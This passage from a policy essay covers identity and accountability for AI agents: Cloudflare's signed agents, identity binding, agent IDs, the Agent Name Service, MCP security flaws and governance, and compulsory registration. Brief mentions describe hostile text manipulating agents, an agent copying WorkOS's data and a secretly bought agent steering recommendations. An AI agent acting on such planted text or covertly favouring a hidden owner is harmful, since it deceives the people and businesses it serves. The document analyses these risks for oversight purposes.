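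Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, introduced a category of "signed agents" in August 2025 for agents that identify themselves with Web Bot Auth signatures. Operators apply to have their agents included, and website owners can allow or block agents in the category. Web Bot Auth is an open standard, so any operator can produce a signature, but whether a site admits the agent depends on Cloudflare's classification and the owner's settings.

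Website owners can override Cloudflare's choices, while Gmail users cannot easily override Google's refusal of a message. Most owners probably leave such settings alone, so the default matters a great deal. A small operator whose agent Cloudflare does not recognise could end up like the family mail server, able to prove its name but still refused. Published criteria, a stated reason for each refusal and an appeal that a person answers within a fixed time would make that less likely. A low limit on requests from unknown agents would also be better than a complete block, because an honest newcomer could then build the record that the gatekeeper wants to see.

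## Who should vouch for an agent

Cloudflare relies partly on what an operator tells it when deciding whether to recognise the operator's agent. No single organisation can check everything a relying party might want to know. A registrar knows which customer controls supplier.example, and a bank knows which company owns an account, but only the supplier knows whether it allowed its billing agent to change the payment details. The right organisation to vouch for an agent therefore depends on which fact the relying party wants to confirm. It also depends on what that organisation would lose if its statement were false, because a company with nothing to lose has little reason to check carefully.

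### Someone to answer for the agent

Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a person or company. Somebody verifies the person's or company's identity, then connects it to the agent or to particular actions, much as a vehicle registry connects a number plate to a driver. The link gives anyone the agent harms someone to pursue, and it can help to show that the agent made a contract on a company's behalf. The owner is not necessarily to blame for everything the agent does. If an employee's agent sends a false invoice, the manager who reviewed it and the employer may share responsibility.

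The identity does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a victim needs it for legal action, as internet providers release subscribers' details in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the relying party might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to drive adoption, partly because fake accounts cost them money. For example, one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with software and opening many accounts to stream it.

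Chan and colleagues class statements about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, as certification, but they leave open who should make each statement. An auditor could inspect the cloud companies that host agents but would miss the agents that users modify and run themselves. The auditor might also have to read an agent's private logs to find out whether hostile text has deceived it.

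An "agent ID" would collect these statements for one running copy of an agent and link any helpers to the agent that created them. Today's login tokens cannot do this because each works at only one service. Two companies may therefore never realise that the same agent attacked them both.

### What each candidate can check

Registrars and registry operators can confirm which account controls a domain. They know less about the person behind the account, since ICANN's standard contract requires a registrar to verify only an email address or phone number. Domain owners pay registrars, so a registrar loses revenue whenever it suspends a domain. It loses little by keeping a fraudulent customer unless ICANN intervenes, which it can ultimately do by cancelling the registrar's accreditation.

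CAs can also check control of a domain, and some verify a company's identity for a higher price. Most are funded by applicants' fees, though donors and sponsors fund Let's Encrypt. CAs have more to lose than registrars, because browser makers can end a CA's business by distrusting its certificates. Browser makers don't have that power over the private CAs that issue ANS identity certificates.

An agent platform can see which software it is running, and a model developer can confirm which model answered a request. Operators pay both the platform and the developer. Either might lose customers or be sued over a false statement, but no outside body can disqualify them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) shows why neither can describe the whole agent. It distinguishes the trained model, the agent that an operator builds on it with instructions and tools, the running process, and the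 authority delegated to it. Two companies can give the same model opposite instructions, and one set of instructions can run in thousands of processes at once. Existing tools can prove which process is making a request but not what it will do next. To establish an agent's version, the developer would have to identify the model, the operator would have to identify the instructions, and the platform would have to identify the process using both.

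Independent auditors can examine what customers never see, such as how an operator tests its releases. But the operator usually pays them, which can lead to lax checks, as it did at TRUSTe. A bad auditor may lose its reputation, but no equivalent of a root programme decides whose audits of agents count. An insurer that covered an agent's mistakes would have a stronger motive to check, because it would have to pay the claims if it misjudged the agent.

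Banks have a legal duty to verify their customers, and they see payments, refunds and disputes. Merchants' fees pay for much of this work. A bank that accepts a fraudulent merchant may have to cover refunds and pay fines, and a card network or regulator can exclude the bank. But banks see only transactions that involve money, so they would not have noticed the agent that copied WorkOS's data.

Governments create some of the facts they vouch for, because a company legally exists once it is in the official register. Fees and taxes fund these registers, and a relying party that dislikes one cannot choose another. A clerk who registers a second company called "Stripe, Inc" has done nothing wrong and loses nothing. Governments are much less able to confirm what software a company is currently running.

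Finally, an operator can vouch for itself with a decentralised identifier, which it creates without asking a registry. A did:key identifier is derived from a public key. Nobody can take it away, but an operator who loses the private key also loses the identity. A did:web identifier points to a file on a domain, so it depends on the registrar and can pass to a stranger when the domain lapses. Both can show that the same key or domain is in use as last time, but not who is using it. A thief can also make ten thousand did:key identifiers for free.

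### Permission is harder to pass on than to give

A user's permission can only come from the user. Andrew Shikiar, head of the login-standards group FIDO Alliance, calls for human authorisation that has limits and that software can verify (*Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, World Economic Forum, 2026). For example, a company's treasurer might sign a statement naming the payment agent, the supplier, a maximum of $50,000 and an expiry date. The bank would check the signature and refuse anything beyond the limit. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, the foundation that oversees LEIs, among the other organisations working on the gap between identity and authority.

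The difficulty begins when the payment agent hands part of the job to another agent. Each handover should narrow the permission, so a helper with a $5,000 limit could pass on $2,000 but not $10,000. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one handover well, but no deployed standard lets a bank verify a whole chain of them. Many companies are not ready for even a single handover. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent acted. Le Fil IA reports that the current revision of ANS does not cover delegation.

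| Fact | Best-placed voucher | Who pays it | What it loses when wrong | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a name | A CA, relying on registrars' and registry operators' records | The domain's owner, or donors | Browsers' trust | Browser makers, and ICANN in the case of a registrar |
| Legal owner | A company register, or a bank or CA that has checked it | Applicants, customers and taxpayers | Little for a register; fines or trust for a bank or CA | Legislators, financial regulators, browser makers |
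| Software version | The developer, operator and platform together | The operator | Customers, possibly a lawsuit | Nobody outside, at present |
| Permission from a user | The user, with a bank enforcing the limit | The user | The user's own money | The user, by withdrawing permission |
| Conduct | Payment networks for disputes, auditors for procedures | Merchants and operators | Refunds and fines, or reputation | Card networks and regulators; for auditors, only their customers |

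Claims about an agent's software version are the least reliable, since everyone able to check them also profits from the agent. Claims about its permission are the most reliable because whoever can check them also loses if they are false, but this holds only while the user deals directly with the bank.

### Three ways to discipline a voucher

ICANN's power comes from the contracts that registrars and the operators of generic endings such as .com must sign to do business. The fees they pay per domain fund most of ICANN's budget. When the registrar RegisterFly failed its customers in 2007, ICANN ended its accreditation and GoDaddy took over more than 850,000 of its names, so the owners kept their domains after the firm that had vouched for them was gone. Most operators of country endings have no comparable contract with ICANN, so a registry for agents under .ai would face fewer of its rules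 than one under .com.

Until 2016 ICANN answered to the US government. It managed the root under a contract with the Department of Commerce, which approved every change before VeriSign made it. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Four American states sued to prevent the handover, but a judge refused to stop it, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016. Under ICANN's new bylaws, groups representing the domain industry, internet users, governments and others can jointly reject its budget or remove its directors. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to cut off Russia's .ru, ICANN refused because it did not think a coordinator should take sides.

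That independence has limits. The US government still has an agreement with VeriSign about .com prices. ICANN is also funded by the domain industry it regulates, and the industry helps write its policies. That is partly why work on bulk registration has been slow.

A proposal in the CA/Browser Forum needs the support of two-thirds of the voting CAs and a majority of the voting browser makers. Website owners and users have no vote. The Forum has no contract it can cancel to punish a CA, so enforcement falls to the companies that keep the lists of trusted CAs. Apple used this power in 2020 when it shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates. This arrangement worked quickly and often protected users, but it gave that power to a handful of unelected companies.

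The EU then tried to bring governments into the decision. Its member states supervise "qualified" CAs, which can issue website certificates that name a legal organisation. In 2021 the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identity, so that browsers would have to recognise these certificates and display the name. A 2023 text also forbade browser makers to add requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation. Supporters wanted people to know who ran a website and disliked leaving the decision to a few mostly American companies.

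Hundreds of security researchers and Mozilla objected. They warned that a government could use a CA it supervised to issue false certificates and intercept traffic anywhere in the EU, and that browsers would be unable to remove the CA. A similar case had arisen in 2019, when Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a certificate that let the state read their encrypted traffic, and browser makers blocked it.

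The final law, from 2024, kept the duty to recognise the certificates and display the name. But it allows browser makers to take precautions when they have well-founded security concerns, provided they notify the authorities. A national supervisor can ask them to stop if it finds nothing wrong. European standards also describe a way to use two certificates. The browser checks the connection using an ordinary certificate from a CA on its own list, and a second certificate from a state-supervised CA names the organisation. Agents could use the same division, with a government-backed body vouching for the legal owner but not deciding which keys an agent's software must accept.

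### Security costs more when it comes late

The rules for a voucher are easiest to set before millions of systems depend on it. Bucknall and colleagues trace how internet engineers tried to add security to protocols already in use, and they divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. The practical obstacles include slower connections, the cost of new equipment and the need to keep working with old systems. The economic obstacles arise when a safer protocol is affordable but brings little benefit until others adopt it.

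Engineers had a standard for encrypting web traffic in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't encrypt by default. Certificates cost money and were hard to install. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and a US order covering all federal websites eventually led more sites to encrypt. IPv6, a replacement for the internet's address system, has also spread slowly. It dates from 1998 and still serves only about half of users.

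MCP already shows signs of the same trouble. In March 2025 its maintainers added an optional login method that let programs register themselves with a server. The method proved hard to implement, and a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues found a flaw in 96.6 per cent of the servers tested. Some flaws let attackers intercept login codes. In November 2025 the maintainers introduced a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

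In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported another weakness. When an application starts an MCP server on the user's own computer, MCP's official development kits pass a command from a settings file straight to the operating system, so anyone who can change the file can run any program. One proposed fix was to start only servers with a verified description. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy and that each application's developer has to protect them. The fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published the new description.

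Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools for scanning and certifying servers, development kits that warn about unverified servers, and purchasing rules at large companies and government agencies. But with today's scanners, the warnings would appear almost every time, and developers would soon turn them off. A purchasing rule looks more promising, because a supplier can lose a contract over it.

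Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their historical argument has limits. They show that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they have not measured whether it already has one. The internet grew out of publicly funded research over decades, whereas companies built the agent protocols in months. They also leave out rivalry between states, which matters a lot in standard-setting. Some weaknesses have no known remedy at any stage, because hostile text can still manipulate the models themselves.

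### Who steers MCP and ANS

Bucknall and colleagues also found that eight companies fill almost all the leadership posts at the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts MCP and whose leaders would have to make such changes. The foundation had 146 members in February 2026 (AAIF, 2026). The eight companies are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight have been "platinum" members since the foundation began, and its charter allows no more than eight such members.

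| Body | Who chooses the leaders | How others can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | A committee of ten contributors drawn at random | Twenty qualified participants can trigger a recall committee, which needs a three-quarters majority |
| AAIF | Each platinum member appoints one board member, and all gold members share one seat | No route for the wider community |
| MCP | Two founders hold the top posts for life, and other senior posts are by invitation | No route for the wider community |
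| ANS | The founding committee has five members, and an election must follow within 12 months | Later elections |

The shared gold seat also represents GoDaddy and the payment company Stripe, which joined in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Silver and associate members have no seat, and even gold members have no seat on the technical committee. An AAIF list shows that the committee's chair is from Anthropic and its co-chair is from Microsoft. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block or OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Only MCP's two lead maintainers may propose changes to how MCP is governed, so people who want more accountability have to persuade those two to propose changes that would reduce their own power.

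The Linux Foundation, the AAIF's parent body, hosts projects with looser arrangements. Contributors to Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. At PyTorch, an AI programming library, a large enough majority of the core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or block a security measure that hurts them, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Dissatisfied developers may copy the code and start a rival project, but the companies most able to support one already back MCP. Influence is also concentrated at the IETF, where the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of draft standards in the 2010s, and many participants work for large technology companies.

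Concentrated control also has an advantage, because a small group can impose a security fix that a large one would debate for years. Bucknall and colleagues concede that this argument may conflict with their first conclusion. Apple did much the same with certificates, but it sold devices to the people it was protecting, while an MCP maintainer's employer may sell the product that needs fixing. A way to remove maintainers would matter most when they have that conflict of interest, and it would barely slow fixes when they don't.

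GoDaddy will lose its majority on the ANS steering committee at the first election, but by then the committee may have settled rules that are hard to reverse. According to Rudra, the other two founding members are Ken Huang, who co-wrote the April draft, and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online. Discussions and decisions are meant to be public. Le Fil IA reports that a GoDaddy employee proposed changing the specification's status from draft to "Active" on 16 November, and that the project had not accepted the change three days later.

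### What the domain industry has to sell

Domain companies have an interest in agents that need domain names. GoDaddy sells domain names, and the registry operator Identity Digital remains an investor in Known, the company behind DNSid, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. A group called Agent Community takes free, non-binding requests for names under .agent, an ending that ICANN has not approved.

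In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), chief strategy and legal officer at the domain registrar GoDaddy, argues that DNS already works as infrastructure for the web and email, that no single company controls it, and that it can adapt to agents. Sine warns that without a shared standard, agents will work best with the shops and payment services their makers prefer.

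The record of DNS shows that it can help people find names and prove control of them, but offers no comparable support for claims about an agent's owner or conduct. Much of the case for using DNS is still right. Most companies already own a domain and could name thousands of agents under it without buying another, which also limits what the domain industry stands to earn. A registry owned by one AI company would give its customers less freedom to leave.

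Sine claims more for the Agent Name Service (ANS) than it offers. He writes that ANS lets a business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and what it is authorised to do. The system Courtney and colleagues describe can prove only which version the operator declared. On authorisation, the ANS website says that applications "still decide what a peer may do".

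In one of Sine's examples, a supplier secretly buys the agent that a customer uses to choose suppliers, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. ANS would not reveal the sale if the domain, keys and declared version stayed the same. A record of the company's ownership might reveal it, and LEI records can include a company's parent. But according to Le Fil IA, ANS has postponed support for LEIs, which the Linux Foundation mentioned when it announced the project in June.

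### Official positions

No government has yet set up a general register of agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. NIST wants American leadership in international standards bodies, community-led open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. The work was still at an early stage in October. That month NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series.

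NIST's guidance does not bind companies, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that it often influences regulators and government purchasing, so it could have the kind of effect that the federal order had on encrypted websites. The government first needs its own unified system for identifying AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had none, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

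Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions in April 2026 and found that none had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the revised eIDAS regulation gives citizens a digital identity wallet, but neither identifies an agent's owner to another agent. China requires labels on AI-generated content and has drafted rules that would bar virtual humans from bypassing identity checks. Singapore issued a voluntary governance framework for agents in January, and Japan's AI law imposes no binding duties.

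An agent that works across borders may have trouble satisfying all the rules that apply to it. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules could still break China's labelling rules. Common standards could help, but many bodies are writing them. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight, including the UN's telecommunications agency, but finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

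### Compulsory registration

Requiring every operator to register could help in cases like the WorkOS break-in, when nobody knew whom to call. It would also make it harder for one person to pose as thousands. But criminals would ignore the requirement or use stolen identities, so it would work only if websites turned away every unregistered agent. That would also exclude honest people who have good reasons not to give their names.

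South Korea tried something similar with people in 2007, when it began requiring users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. Officials found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9 to 13 per cent in the following year, though verified names may deter payment fraud better than they deter insults. The stored identities also became a target, and in 2011 hackers stole the personal data of 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012.

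An agent's activity can reveal more about its user than a comment does. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only part of that information, but if the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the airline, the clinic and the recruiter could combine their records. If the agent used 20 services, 190 pairs of them could do this.

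An agent could avoid this by showing each service a different identifier. Flanagan points out that a service can identify the software without identifying its user, and confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. But separate identifiers also hide an attacker who moves between services, a pattern that Chan and colleagues want agent IDs to expose. An intermediary that knows which identifiers belong to the same agent could compare them after a complaint. That intermediary would hold the kind of data that leaked in South Korea, and Chan and colleagues add that criminals could use a leak of agents' activity to find users worth attacking.

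Anyone could once look up the name and address of most domain owners, which helped investigators but also spammers and stalkers. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars hid most of these details. Investigators now have to ask for them, and a registrar can refuse. The change protected ordinary owners but slowed investigations, so an agent registry that does the same should decide in advance who may ask for details, what evidence they must provide and how quickly the registry must answer.

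Compulsory registration would also make deregistration a way to shut an agent down. In November 2010 US customs officials seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement. They returned it about a year later without bringing a case. In February 2011 the authorities seized mooo.com while pursuing child abuse material and disabled about 84,000 websites that shared the domain, nearly all unconnected with the investigation. The same mistake could disable agents that share a platform's domain.

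Automatic enforcement could do even more damage. Suppose a registry has a million agents, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detection software correctly classifies 99 per cent of each group. It would remove 990 malicious agents and 9,990 honest ones, so about ten in every eleven removals would be mistakes. A government with influence over the registry could also use removal to silence a critic's agent.

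The danger shrinks if registration is compulsory only for certain actions, such as moving large sums or signing contracts, where the other party clearly needs to know who is responsible. A person could still use an unregistered agent to read public websites or contact a journalist. Registries could also hide a suspect agent from searches before revoking it, as ANS allows. The operator would keep the domain and the keys, so the supplier's existing customers could keep paying its invoices during an appeal.
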